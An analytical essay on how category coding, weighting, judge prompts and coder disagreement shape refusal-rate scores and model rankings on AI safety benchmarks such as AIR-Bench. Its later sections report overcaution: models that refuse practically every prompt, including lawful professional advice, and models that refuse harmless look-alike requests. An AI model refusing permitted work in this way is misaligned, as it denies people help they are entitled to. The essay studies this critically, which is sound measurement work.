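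The choice of categories for each law matters because AIR-Bench also reports average refusal rates for particular laws and company policies. For the AI Act, it reports one average for the 11 categories that it treats as unacceptable or high-risk, and another for all 23 that the Act mentions. The 11 include advice in heavily regulated industries. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and tools that help judges research the law, but it has no general entry for legal, medical or financial advice, so a second coder could reasonably leave this category out. If a model refuses 75% of prompts in each of the other ten categories and 15% in this one, leaving it out raises the model's average from about 70% to 75%, even though the prompts, responses and grades are the same.

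### How splitting a category changes its weight

If every level-4 category has the same number of prompts and the score is an average over all prompts, a risk's weight depends on how many categories the coders divided it into. With six base prompts per category, a risk divided into two categories has 12 base prompts, and the same risk divided into 20 has 120. If there are 300 other categories, the risk's weight in the score rises from 0.7% to 6.3%.

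This matters for AIR-Bench because nearly half of its level-4 categories fall under one heading. The table shows each heading's weight when all level-4 categories count equally and when all level-3 categories do.

| Level-1 heading | Weight by level-4 categories | Weight by level-3 categories |
|---|---|---|
| System & Operational Risks | 12% | 13% |
| Content Safety Risks | 25% | 38% |
| Societal Risks | 17% | 31% |
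| Legal & Rights-Related Risks | 46% | 18% |

Zeng and colleagues define the refusal rate as the percentage of scores that are 1. Taken literally, this counts every prompt equally, so the weights in the overall rate would be roughly those in the middle column. But they also call the overall figure an "average refusal rate", which could mean the average of the 45 level-3 rates. Anyone with the graded responses can calculate both.

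The middle column is approximate because the number of base prompts per category varies. But every category has at least five, so the legal heading must account for between 39% and 55% of the 1,873.

Discrimination makes up 19% of the level-4 categories in AIR 2024, largely because AIR 2024 has a separate category for each pairing of an activity with a characteristic. If activities and characteristics were listed separately, discrimination would make up only 8%. This difference can change a model's overall score. With equal numbers of prompts per category, a hypothetical model that refused half of the discrimination prompts and 90% of all others would have an overall refusal rate of 82% under the paired categories and 87% under the separate ones.

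Averaging over level-3 categories would mostly solve this problem, because splitting a risk within a level-3 category would no longer increase that category's weight. The score would then depend, though, on how many level-3 categories the coders had created under each heading. A team could instead weight categories by severity of harm, but people would have to judge severity and might disagree about that as well.

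### Prompts in the wrong category

Prompts can also be assigned to the wrong category even when the list of categories is right. A misclassification matrix describes these errors. Each row is a true category, each column is an assigned category, and each entry is the probability that a prompt from that row's category is assigned to that column's category. The following example has two categories with 100 prompts each.

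| True category | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | True refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The prompts assigned to A are 80 that belong there and 20 that belong to B, so the observed refusal rates are

A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

B: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

The model's strength in A and weakness in B both look smaller than they are, and the gap between the two category scores shrinks from 0.70 to 0.42. The average over all 200 prompts is still 0.55, because moving a prompt between categories doesn't change the model's response to it. A benchmark can therefore have an accurate overall score but misleading category scores.

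For any number of categories, the observed rate in category k is

observed rate = Σ n_j m_jk r_j ÷ Σ n_j m_jk,

where n_j is the number of prompts that truly belong to category j, m_jk is the matrix entry for row j and column k, r_j is the true refusal rate, and the sums run over all the true categories. The sizes matter a great deal. If A has 300 prompts and B still has 100, the same matrix gives observed rates of 0.85 and 0.50. B now consists of 80 correctly assigned prompts and 60 from A, so its refusal rate is two and a half times the true one. Small categories are especially vulnerable to mistakes of this kind.

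Under simple assumptions, kappa indicates how much the gap shrinks. Suppose the two categories are equally common, and two coders each misclassify a share e of the prompts, making their mistakes independently. The kappa between them is then (1 − 2e)², and the observed gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap, so the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the square root of kappa. An error rate of 20% corresponds to a kappa of 0.36. A kappa of 0.60 corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, and the observed rates in the example would then be 0.82 and 0.28. If the coders make the same mistakes, kappa will be higher, and the observed gap will be smaller than this calculation implies.

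Researchers who know the matrix can reverse the calculation. In the equal-sized example, dividing the observed gap of 0.42 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 0.70. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes about the error rate. Assuming an error rate of 10% would give estimated refusal rates of 0.81 and 0.29, and assuming 30% would give a refusal rate above 100% for A.

This model suits benchmarks whose builders sort existing questions into categories. SALAD-Bench combines eight public benchmarks and labels their questions with its own risk categories. The model fits AIR-Bench less well, because people and models wrote each prompt for a particular category. A prompt written for the threats category is about threats even if the AIR 2024 team misread the clause behind that category. The matrix also can't represent a category that the coders missed, because it has no column for it. Nor can it represent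 a risk that they divided too finely, because every prompt still fits its category.

### A precedent from party manifestos

Political scientists have already measured coding errors and estimated their effect on a published score. The Comparative Manifesto Project has coders divide parties' election programmes into short statements and assign each one to a policy category. Researchers use the shares of left-wing and right-wing statements to place parties on a scale. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, point out that nearly every manifesto has been coded only once, by a single coder. They had trained coders code test manifestos, then used the results to estimate how often coders confused one category with another and to simulate the effect on party positions. They concluded that misclassification was a serious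 problem and that the project should use a much simpler set of categories.

To illustrate such a simulation, suppose a manifesto has 100 statements, of which 40 are left-wing, 20 are right-wing and 40 are neither. Its score is the right-wing share minus the left-wing share, which is −20. Now suppose coders mistake 10% of left-wing statements for right-wing ones and 10% of right-wing statements for left-wing ones. A computer draws a new code for each statement using those probabilities, calculates the score and repeats this many times. The average simulated score is −16, and about 95% of the scores fall between −25 and −7.

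The wide range in the simulation comes from chance differences in which statements each coder gets wrong, and averaging the results of many coders would narrow it. Averaging would not remove the shift from −20 to −16, because each coder's errors tend to make the party look slightly more moderate.

*The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) criticizes ordinary practice more broadly. Teams improve their coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, then resolve the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis. The paper shows that this can produce severely biased estimates.

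The manifesto researchers published replication materials and a dataset of estimated errors, *CMP Random Error Estimates*, so that other researchers can avoid this by including the estimates in their own analyses. Three of the manifesto researchers later tested a cheaper way to get many readings of each text. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) gave political texts to large numbers of non-experts online and got results comparable to those of experts.

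The comparison with AI benchmarks is imperfect because a party's score comes directly from the codes, while a model's score also depends on prompts written after the coding. The manifesto method would apply more directly to AIR 2024's company coverage scores and to claims about how much of a taxonomy a benchmark covers, because both are counts of codes.

### Coverage claims are also codes

Zeng and colleagues justify their benchmark partly by comparing three other benchmarks with AIR 2024's 45 level-3 categories. They found 23 of the categories in HEx-PHI (51%), 12 in HarmBench (reported as 26%) and 32 in SALAD-Bench (71%). Each figure is the sum of 45 decisions about whether a benchmark addresses a category, so changing one decision changes the percentage by about two points.

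Two versions of the paper describe the gaps differently. *AIR-Bench 2024*, a workshop version, states that the existing benchmarks don't address discrimination, non-consensual intimate images or automated decisions in high-risk sectors. The conference version lists the last two among the categories missing from all three benchmarks, but not discrimination. Both versions report a maximum coverage of 71%. The workshop text may have misdescribed a correct table, or the team may have changed its mind about discrimination without updating the total.

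A coverage claim also needs a rule for how closely a question must relate to a category. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves benchmark questions relevant to a given topic. Ten people helped evaluate it, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was relatively low for several sets of questions. One disagreement concerned an exam question about the origin of mitochondria. A person who judged it irrelevant commented that the topic description was so broad that almost anything in the field could qualify.

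Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 capabilities and nine tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. To choose the model, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. They checked their agreement on a fifth of the sample and settled their differences through discussion. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' labels best, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

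Those values are high, but they come mostly from common categories. The model found only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, and there is about a 95% chance that none of them was in the experts' sample, so the sample can't show how many such questions the model missed. The count also depends on how the categories are defined. One of the six benchmarks, MMLU, has entire subjects on virology and computer security, so a coder who counted relevant background knowledge would have found many more questions about CBRN threats and cyberattacks.

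Prandi and colleagues then decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the Code's four main risks, because the Code doesn't specify this. They report that 88.2% of the questions cover harmful manipulation. The next table shows that figure recalculated with fewer components.

| What counts as covering harmful manipulation | Labels counted | Share of 194,955 questions |
|---|---|---|
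| All five components | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| The same without hallucination | 67,206 | 34.5% |
| Only the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.3% |

The published total counts labels, so a question with several labels counts more than once. Most labels are for hallucination, and most of those come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues warn that this confuses ignorance with making things up, but they still conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping. Their finding that the benchmarks largely ignore loss of control is much better supported, since even their broad list of components for that risk gives only 0.4%.

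### From the AI Act to a test suite

Researchers can also start with a law and look for benchmarks that test its requirements. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) did this for the AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They extracted the Act's requirements, translated them into technical ones and chose existing benchmarks to measure them. They then tested 12 language models.

Coders could disagree at each of these steps. For example, the Act calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", but Guldimann and colleagues note that researchers lack suitable tools for measuring explainability and that "appropriate" leaves the required level open. Someone else might have scored a rough substitute, such as whether a model can describe its own reasoning. Guldimann and colleagues instead identify requirements that current tools can't assess, which is more informative than an unreliable score.

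Guldimann and colleagues also combine the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and general-purpose models with systemic risk. A single product may not have to meet all of these, so they label each requirement with the type of system it applies to. Users can then select the relevant results, but must make another legal judgement to decide which type a product belongs to. Guldimann and colleagues state that their interpretation has no legal force.

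### Agreement figures in newer benchmarks

More recent work on regulatory text often reports how well annotators agreed. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can judge if an AI system's documentation complies with the AI Act. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) tests whether models can spot contradictions between jurisdictions' rules for the life sciences. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) evaluates a system that turns clauses of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation into software requirements. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) includes a benchmark for judging whether a text meets a rule drawn from one of three regulations.

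| Source | Who labelled the items | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *AIReg-Bench* | Six legal experts, three per excerpt | Alpha 0.65 |
| *RegDivergence-101* | Two people from technology companies | Kappa 0.85 |
| *From Regulation to Requirements* | Requirements engineers | Alpha 0.81 on a shared subset |
| *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* | Three of its authors | Kappa 0.73 to 0.91 on 35 contested items, with a rubric |

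None of these figures measures whether a second team would derive the same risk categories from the same policies. They also come from different tasks, so the legal experts weren't necessarily the worst coders, even though their figure is the lowest. *AIReg-Bench* attributes its alpha to the subjectivity of legal judgements and says it is too low for strong conclusions. *From Regulation to Requirements* has a higher alpha, but acknowledges that its labels represent engineers' understanding of the law. Only one person labelled each clause outside the shared subset.

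The kappa in *RegDivergence-101* is unusual because the two coders had different instructions. One worked from definitions, while the other considered what each rule would require of a company running a clinical trial. Their agreement suggests that the labels don't depend much on which approach a coder takes. They disagreed on ten of the 101 pairs of rules. The wording of the source papers settled six of these, and the other four kept the first coder's label even though they were borderline.

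*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* describes a benchmark whose labels Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted. Three people independently checked 75 of the labels. They could answer that a text met the rule, that it didn't, or that the rule didn't apply. The model's label differed from their most common answer on 18 items. In 12 of these, the model had marked the rule as unmet where a person had answered that it didn't apply.

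The main agreement figure in that study combines "unmet" and "not applicable" into one answer. If people's most common answer was "not applicable" in all 12 cases, combining the two raises agreement with the model from 76% to 92%. Combining them is reasonable for a system that only needs to know whether a text has met a rule, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark that reports results by law, because whether a law applies to an activity determines which prompts count toward that law's score.

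## What coding disagreement does to claims that one model is safer

When Zeng and colleagues ran AIR-Bench on 22 models in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, 89%, and Databricks' DBRX Instruct had the lowest, 15%. It is tempting to conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet was the safer model under the laws and policies behind the benchmark. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The categories represent what the law or policy covers.
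2. The prompts represent the categories.
3. The judge grades the responses correctly.
4. The weights given to the categories are defensible.
5. Refusing is the safe response to these prompts.

Agreement between coders is direct evidence only about whether the categories represent the text, and it is incomplete evidence because coders can misread the text in the same way. It is indirect evidence about the weights, because coders decide how finely to divide a risk, and about whether refusing is the safe response, because coders decide whether a clause bans an activity outright or allows it under conditions. It provides no evidence about the judge's accuracy or about whether a handful of requests is a fair sample of a category.

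Perfect agreement between coders doesn't guarantee that a safety ranking is right. A ranking can still be right when the coders disagreed a lot, provided one model is so far ahead that every coder's version of the benchmark puts the models in the same order.

### How far new weights can move a lead

Suppose models A and B have refusal rates a_j and b_j in category j, and d_j = a_j − b_j is A's lead there. If the weights w_j add up to 1, A's overall lead is

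lead = Σ w_j d_j.

If A leads in every category, this sum is positive whatever the weights are. Disagreement among coders about which categories belong in the benchmark, or how finely to split them, can then change the size of A's lead but not which model ranks higher.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) provides a real example, although it ranks four language models used as safety judges rather than the models they grade. The ranking combines three measures of each judge's inconsistency. When the researchers drew the weights for these measures at random, GPT-5.4-mini came first in essentially every draw because it did best on all three. Either DeepSeek or Gemini Flash came last, depending on how the researchers treated the Gemini answers that their software couldn't read.

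If B leads in some categories, a change of weights can reverse the order, but only if it moves enough weight. When a share t of the total weight moves from some categories to others, A's lead changes by at most

t × (largest d_j − smallest d_j).

The change reaches this limit only if all the moved weight goes from the category where A does best against B to the one where A does worst.

Claude 3 Sonnet led DBRX Instruct by 74 points. Its lead in any one category must be between −100 and 100 points, so the largest and smallest d_j differ by at most 200. Closing the gap would require moving at least 74 ÷ 200, or 37%, of the weight. If the 45 level-3 categories count equally, that is the weight of almost 17 of them. Moving 37% would be enough only if DBRX refused everything in some categories where Claude refused nothing. If DBRX never led by more than 10 points, the minimum would be 74 ÷ 110,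 or 67%.

Coding choices can shift a lot of weight between risk categories, though. Switching AIR-Bench from equal level-4 weights to equal level-3 weights cuts the share of Legal & Rights-Related Risks from 46% to 18%, which moves 28% of the total weight to other categories. That shift could easily reverse a small lead between models, but not a 74-point one. Zeng and colleagues place Claude 3 Haiku beside Sonnet at the top of their results, and the order of those two is weak evidence of which is safer.

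When two models have similar average scores, a change in category weights can easily reverse their ranking, because the models may still differ widely within categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined pairs of models whose overall accuracy on general benchmarks differed by no more than five percentage points. The median difference was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points within individual subjects. For example, a pair would fit both figures if model A led model B by 5.94 points in half of the subjects and trailed by 3.46 in the other half. Moving about 13% of the total weight from the first half to the second would erase A's lead.

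### Turning coder agreement into a limit

The share of weight that moves can be estimated from how well coders agree. Suppose two coders each decide which categories a law covers, each chooses the same number, and every chosen category counts equally. If the Jaccard similarity between their lists is J, then switching from one list to the other moves a share

t = (1 − J) ÷ (1 + J).

For example, if two coders each choose three categories and share two, their Jaccard similarity is 2/4. One of each coder's three categories differs, so a third of the weight moves to another category.

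The people who coded company documents for *Unmitigated?* had mean similarities between 0.48 and 0.64. If coders agreed about equally well on which categories a law covers, t would be between 22% and 35%. This estimate is rough because the similarities describe the risks coded in single passages rather than in a whole law. At these values of t, Claude 3 Sonnet would still be ahead of DBRX Instruct even in the worst case, if its 74-point lead also held for the categories on the first coder's list. But if A's lead over B were 60 points larger in its best category than in its worst, a lead of up to 13 points could disappear at a t of 22%, and up to 21 points at 35%.

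The worst case is unlikely when coders disagree about categories that resemble the rest, but it is more realistic when the disputed categories have unusual scores, as some evidence suggests they do. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark in four languages, found that models were weakest in automated decision-making and advice in heavily regulated industries, where many scored below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all models scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity and a few other subjects. The place of both weak categories under the AI Act is also open to dispute.

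### Two disputed categories that reverse an order

In this invented example, two coders agree that a law covers five categories. Across those five, model A refuses 90% of prompts on average and model B refuses 86%. One coder thinks the law also covers two more categories. In the first, which might be professional advice, A refuses 20% and B refuses 55%. In the second, A refuses 60% and B refuses 70%.

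| Categories included | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five undisputed categories | 90.0% | 86.0% | 4.0 points |
| Those five and the second disputed category | 85.0% | 83.3% | 1.7 points |
| Those five and the first disputed category | 78.3% | 80.8% | −2.5 points |
| All seven | 75.7% | 79.3% | −3.6 points |

Neither model's behaviour changes between the rows. A is ahead only when the two disputed categories together have less than 15% of the weight. In a list of seven categories they have 29%, so A falls behind.

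Only the dispute about professional advice changes which model leads. A leads in both rows without that category and trails in both rows with it, whatever the coders decide about the other disputed category. A team with limited time should therefore ask a lawyer about the advice category first, but an agreement figure would not have shown which dispute to settle first.

The two coders' lists put the models in opposite orders, yet their agreement could still look acceptable. Suppose they had considered all 45 level-3 categories and agreed that the law didn't cover the other 38. They would have made the same decision on 43 of 45, giving an alpha of 0.81, which is above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800. Conversely, a much lower alpha wouldn't change the ranking if A led in every category the coders disagreed about.

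### Averages for one law or one company

Scores for a single law are averages over fewer categories, so each coding decision affects them more. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 3 points over the 11 categories that AIR-Bench treats as unacceptable or high-risk under the AI Act, and one of those categories, where A leads by 40 points, is one that a second coder would leave out. Without that category, A trails by 0.7 points. If the same 3-point lead were an average over all 23 categories that the Act mentions, A would still lead by 1.3 points after the category was removed.

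Zeng and colleagues also score Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against their developers' own policies. They link 31 level-3 categories to Anthropic's policy, 32 to OpenAI's newer policy and 31 to its older one. This is a sensible way to check whether models follow their developer's rules, but a poor way to compare safety between companies, because each company has a different test.

Adding a category with score s to an average of m over n categories changes the average by

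(s − m) ÷ (n + 1).

If a model's refusal rate averages 80% over 31 categories, adding a disputed category in which it refuses 20% lowers the average by 1.9 points. Removing a 20% category from a 32-category list that averages 80% raises the average by 1.9 points. A second coder who added such a category for one company and removed one for the other would shift the gap between them by almost four points. Adding five such categories for only one company would lower its average by about eight points.

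A model that refuses more prompts in every category can still have a lower average if each model is scored on its own developer's list of categories. Suppose A refuses 95% of prompts in easy categories and 30% in hard ones, while B refuses 90% and 20%. If the policy of A's developer covers 21 easy categories and ten hard ones, A averages 74%. If the policy of B's developer covers 30 easy categories and two hard ones, B averages 86%. B scores 12 points higher because its developer prohibits fewer of the uses that B usually fails to refuse.

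The simplest remedy is to score both models against both policies, so that each comparison holds them to the same rules. If A ranks as safer under both, the order doesn't depend on the choice of policy. Another option is to use only the categories that the policies share, but this discards the subjects on which the companies' rules differ, and coders can still disagree about which categories are shared.

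The same model can be scored against both of OpenAI's policies, which makes them a useful check. Their totals of 31 and 32 categories show little about how much the lists differ. The newer list could have kept every category and added one, or dropped five and added six.

### Changes that reweighting leaves out

The limit on how much a model's lead can change depends on each model's score within a category staying the same. It doesn't apply if a second team writes different prompts, uses a different judge or defines a category differently.

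*AIR-BENCH Live* shows that new prompts can change models' scores even when the categories come from the same taxonomy. It ran 14 models on both the old and the new English prompts with the same judge. Scores were 0.06 lower on the new prompts on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.20 and Kimi K2 lost 0.19, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained slightly. A model that had been 0.15 behind DeepSeek V3.2 and kept its score would have overtaken it, with no change in the coding or the weights.

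Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, come closest to showing what happens when several teams build tests from similar policies. They took five benchmarks whose categories all derive from major AI providers' usage policies and ran 13 open models on the prompts from each. They then graded every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method for each model.

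The scoring method affected the share of responses judged unsafe more than the prompts did, although with 13 models the evidence is only suggestive. Swapping the scoring method while keeping the prompts produced a median standard deviation of 0.155 in that share, compared with 0.099 when the prompts were swapped and the scoring method was kept. In the most extreme case, one benchmark's method rated 97% of the responses to its prompts unsafe, while another's rated only about 12% of the same responses unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the first method out of the rankings because it barely distinguished between models.

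The safest and least safe models mostly stayed near the same rank. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models edited to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, including one trained further on financial text that spanned nine rank positions.

The results by category are more relevant to coding. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how similar the models' rankings were across benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They compared this with how similar a single benchmark's rankings were across categories.

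| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A model that does well on one benchmark's privacy prompts may do badly on another's. The teams may have understood "privacy" differently, but differences in the prompts and scoring could also explain the result, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name and did not recode the policies. The result is still a reason for caution about AIR-Bench's overall score, because privacy makes up 23% of it if level-4 categories count equally.

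The wording of the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of a judge prompt that all used the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each version to the same responses from six models, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

DeepSeek V3 was nevertheless the least safe model under all 12 versions. On average, two versions ordered only about one pair of models in 15 differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, had a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 under nine versions, a higher rate under two and the same rate under one. MiniMax M2's place as the safest model was less stable than Zhang says. When Zhang resampled the test requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 differed between judge prompts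 in 51.5% of the resamples.

Most of the variation probably came from copyright, which made up a quarter of the requests. Its harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether some of these responses, such as paraphrases of protected text, are harmful. Better coding of policy texts might help, since a precise rule about paraphrases would leave the judge less to decide.

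Another test found much smaller effects, possibly because its criteria were detailed. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models for robots understand risks, the judge compares each response with a reference answer under fixed criteria. Replacing the judge changed no score by more than 1.5 points and reordered only three models, whose original scores were within 1.9 points of one another.

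Ambiguous responses can also affect which model looks safer on AIR-Bench, because its refusal rate counts a grade of 0.5 as zero. Suppose model A refuses 80% of prompts and helps with the rest, while model B refuses 75%, responds ambiguously to 15% and helps with 10%. A leads by 5 points on the refusal rate, but B leads by 2.5 points if ambiguous responses earn half a point. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, found that such scoring choices substantially reordered models on AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives half points, so Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.89 in 2026 isn't comparable with Claude 3 Sonnet's 89% in 2024.

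Chance also matters when results are close. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* criticises AIR-Bench for reporting refusal rates without confidence intervals. For a refusal rate of 89%, the 95% interval would be about ±0.8 points if all 5,694 prompts were independent, and about ±1.4 points if the three wordings of each request always got the same result. For a typical level-3 category, which has about 42 separate requests, it would be roughly ±9 points. These intervals don't include variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with different random seeds and temperature settings, and found that refusal decisions were highly unstable for 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts.

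### When refusing is the wrong answer

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, because safety requirements vary between jurisdictions and uses, and because models can be overcautious.

This objection has become more pressing as scores have risen. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00, so they refuse practically every prompt, including requests for professional advice and automated decisions. Reweighting the scores could not put another model clearly ahead of them. But a bank that wanted help with a lawful loan assessment, which an employee would check, might reasonably prefer a lower-scoring model.

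Coders' readings of a law can change what a benchmark counts as a good answer. Suppose model A refuses 95% of prompts about automated decisions, model B refuses 5%, and the category is one of 45 with equal weight. If refusals count as good answers, the category adds 2 points to A's overall lead. If a second coder reads the law as allowing these decisions with human review, and both models always mention that requirement when they help, the category should add nothing. If the law clearly permits the requests and the benchmark counts refusals as failures, the category subtracts 2 points from A's lead, a change of 4 from the first case. Removing a category usually changes the comparison less than reversing what it rewards.

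A higher refusal rate may also reflect a general readiness to refuse. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (Spearman correlation 0.84). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family had safety scores of 98% to 99% but complied with only 78% to 84% of the harmless requests. Some of A's lead on a refusal benchmark could therefore come from rejecting anything that looks risky, although the correlation doesn't mean that cautious models are unsafe.

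Scale Labs' leaderboard for its FORTRESS benchmark gives each model a risk score for potentially harmful content and an over-refusal score for rejecting benign requests. If one model does better than another on both, there is good reason to call it the better model on that benchmark. If it does better on only one, the comparison depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes, which coders can't learn from a usage policy.

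Even with two scores, a benchmark result doesn't by itself show how safe a model is in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that AIR-Bench doesn't discuss how its refusal rates translate into risk once a company deploys a model. A refusal matters little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere, and one helpful answer about a serious crime could outweigh hundreds of poor answers about credit. The claim that a model "refuses more of the prompts linked to this law" is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it is "safer under this law".

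### Rescoring models under each coder's list

A team can test whether coding disagreement affects its ranking of models. At least two coders independently decide which of the benchmark's categories a law covers, and the team keeps each coder's list instead of merging them. It then uses the responses and grades it already has to calculate every model's average under each list, and reports each model's highest and lowest rank.

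In the invented example, A and B would each range from first to second place. Suppose a third model, C, refuses 80% of prompts in the undisputed categories and 50% and 60% in the two disputed ones. C comes third under every version, even though it does better than A on professional advice. The team could therefore report that C refuses the least, and that the order of A and B depends on a disputed reading of the law.

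The team can also try every combination of disputed categories to find which disputes change the order. Ten disputes produce 1,024 combinations, which a computer can score almost instantly. But if A leads in 70% of them, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that A is safer, because some combinations may match no coder's reading of the law. The report should present the coders' own complete lists first.

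For each version, the team should also resample the requests to get a confidence interval, keeping different wordings of the same request together. If the coders disagree about what a category means, rescoring isn't enough. For example, if a coder reads Gemma's clause on government services as a ban on misrepresentation, the team has to write new prompts to test that reading and run the models again.

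No published study appears to have rescored models under separate human codings of the same law or policy, but several have done something similar with other kinds of labels. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels at observed disagreement rates and recalculated the rankings 1,000 times. The average Spearman correlation with the original ranking was between 0.93 and 0.98.

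*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act, is closer in method because it changed the annotations behind the test questions. It kept every model's answers fixed and altered 32.7% of the records, the rate at which another language model had disagreed with one of the annotations. It repeated this 300 times. The caution score kept its sign for every cautious model except Qwen3-32B, whose original score was very close to zero.

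These results are encouraging for claims based on large differences between models, but they probably understate the effect of disagreement between policy coders. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas a coder's decisions follow from a few general rules. Someone who thinks that a ban on illegal content covers fraud will probably add other crimes too, and all of those categories will favour whichever model is stricter about crime. *XL-SafetyBench* cautions that its simulations don't rule out systematic bias. A simulation for policy texts should therefore switch whole rules on and off instead of changing individual codes.

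AIR-Bench would be a convenient place to start. Its leaderboard has grown to 66 models, from the 22 that Zeng and colleagues tested, and the graded responses to individual prompts are public, so no one would have to run a model again. Two coders who each checked the 45 level-3 categories against the AI Act would make only 90 decisions in total.
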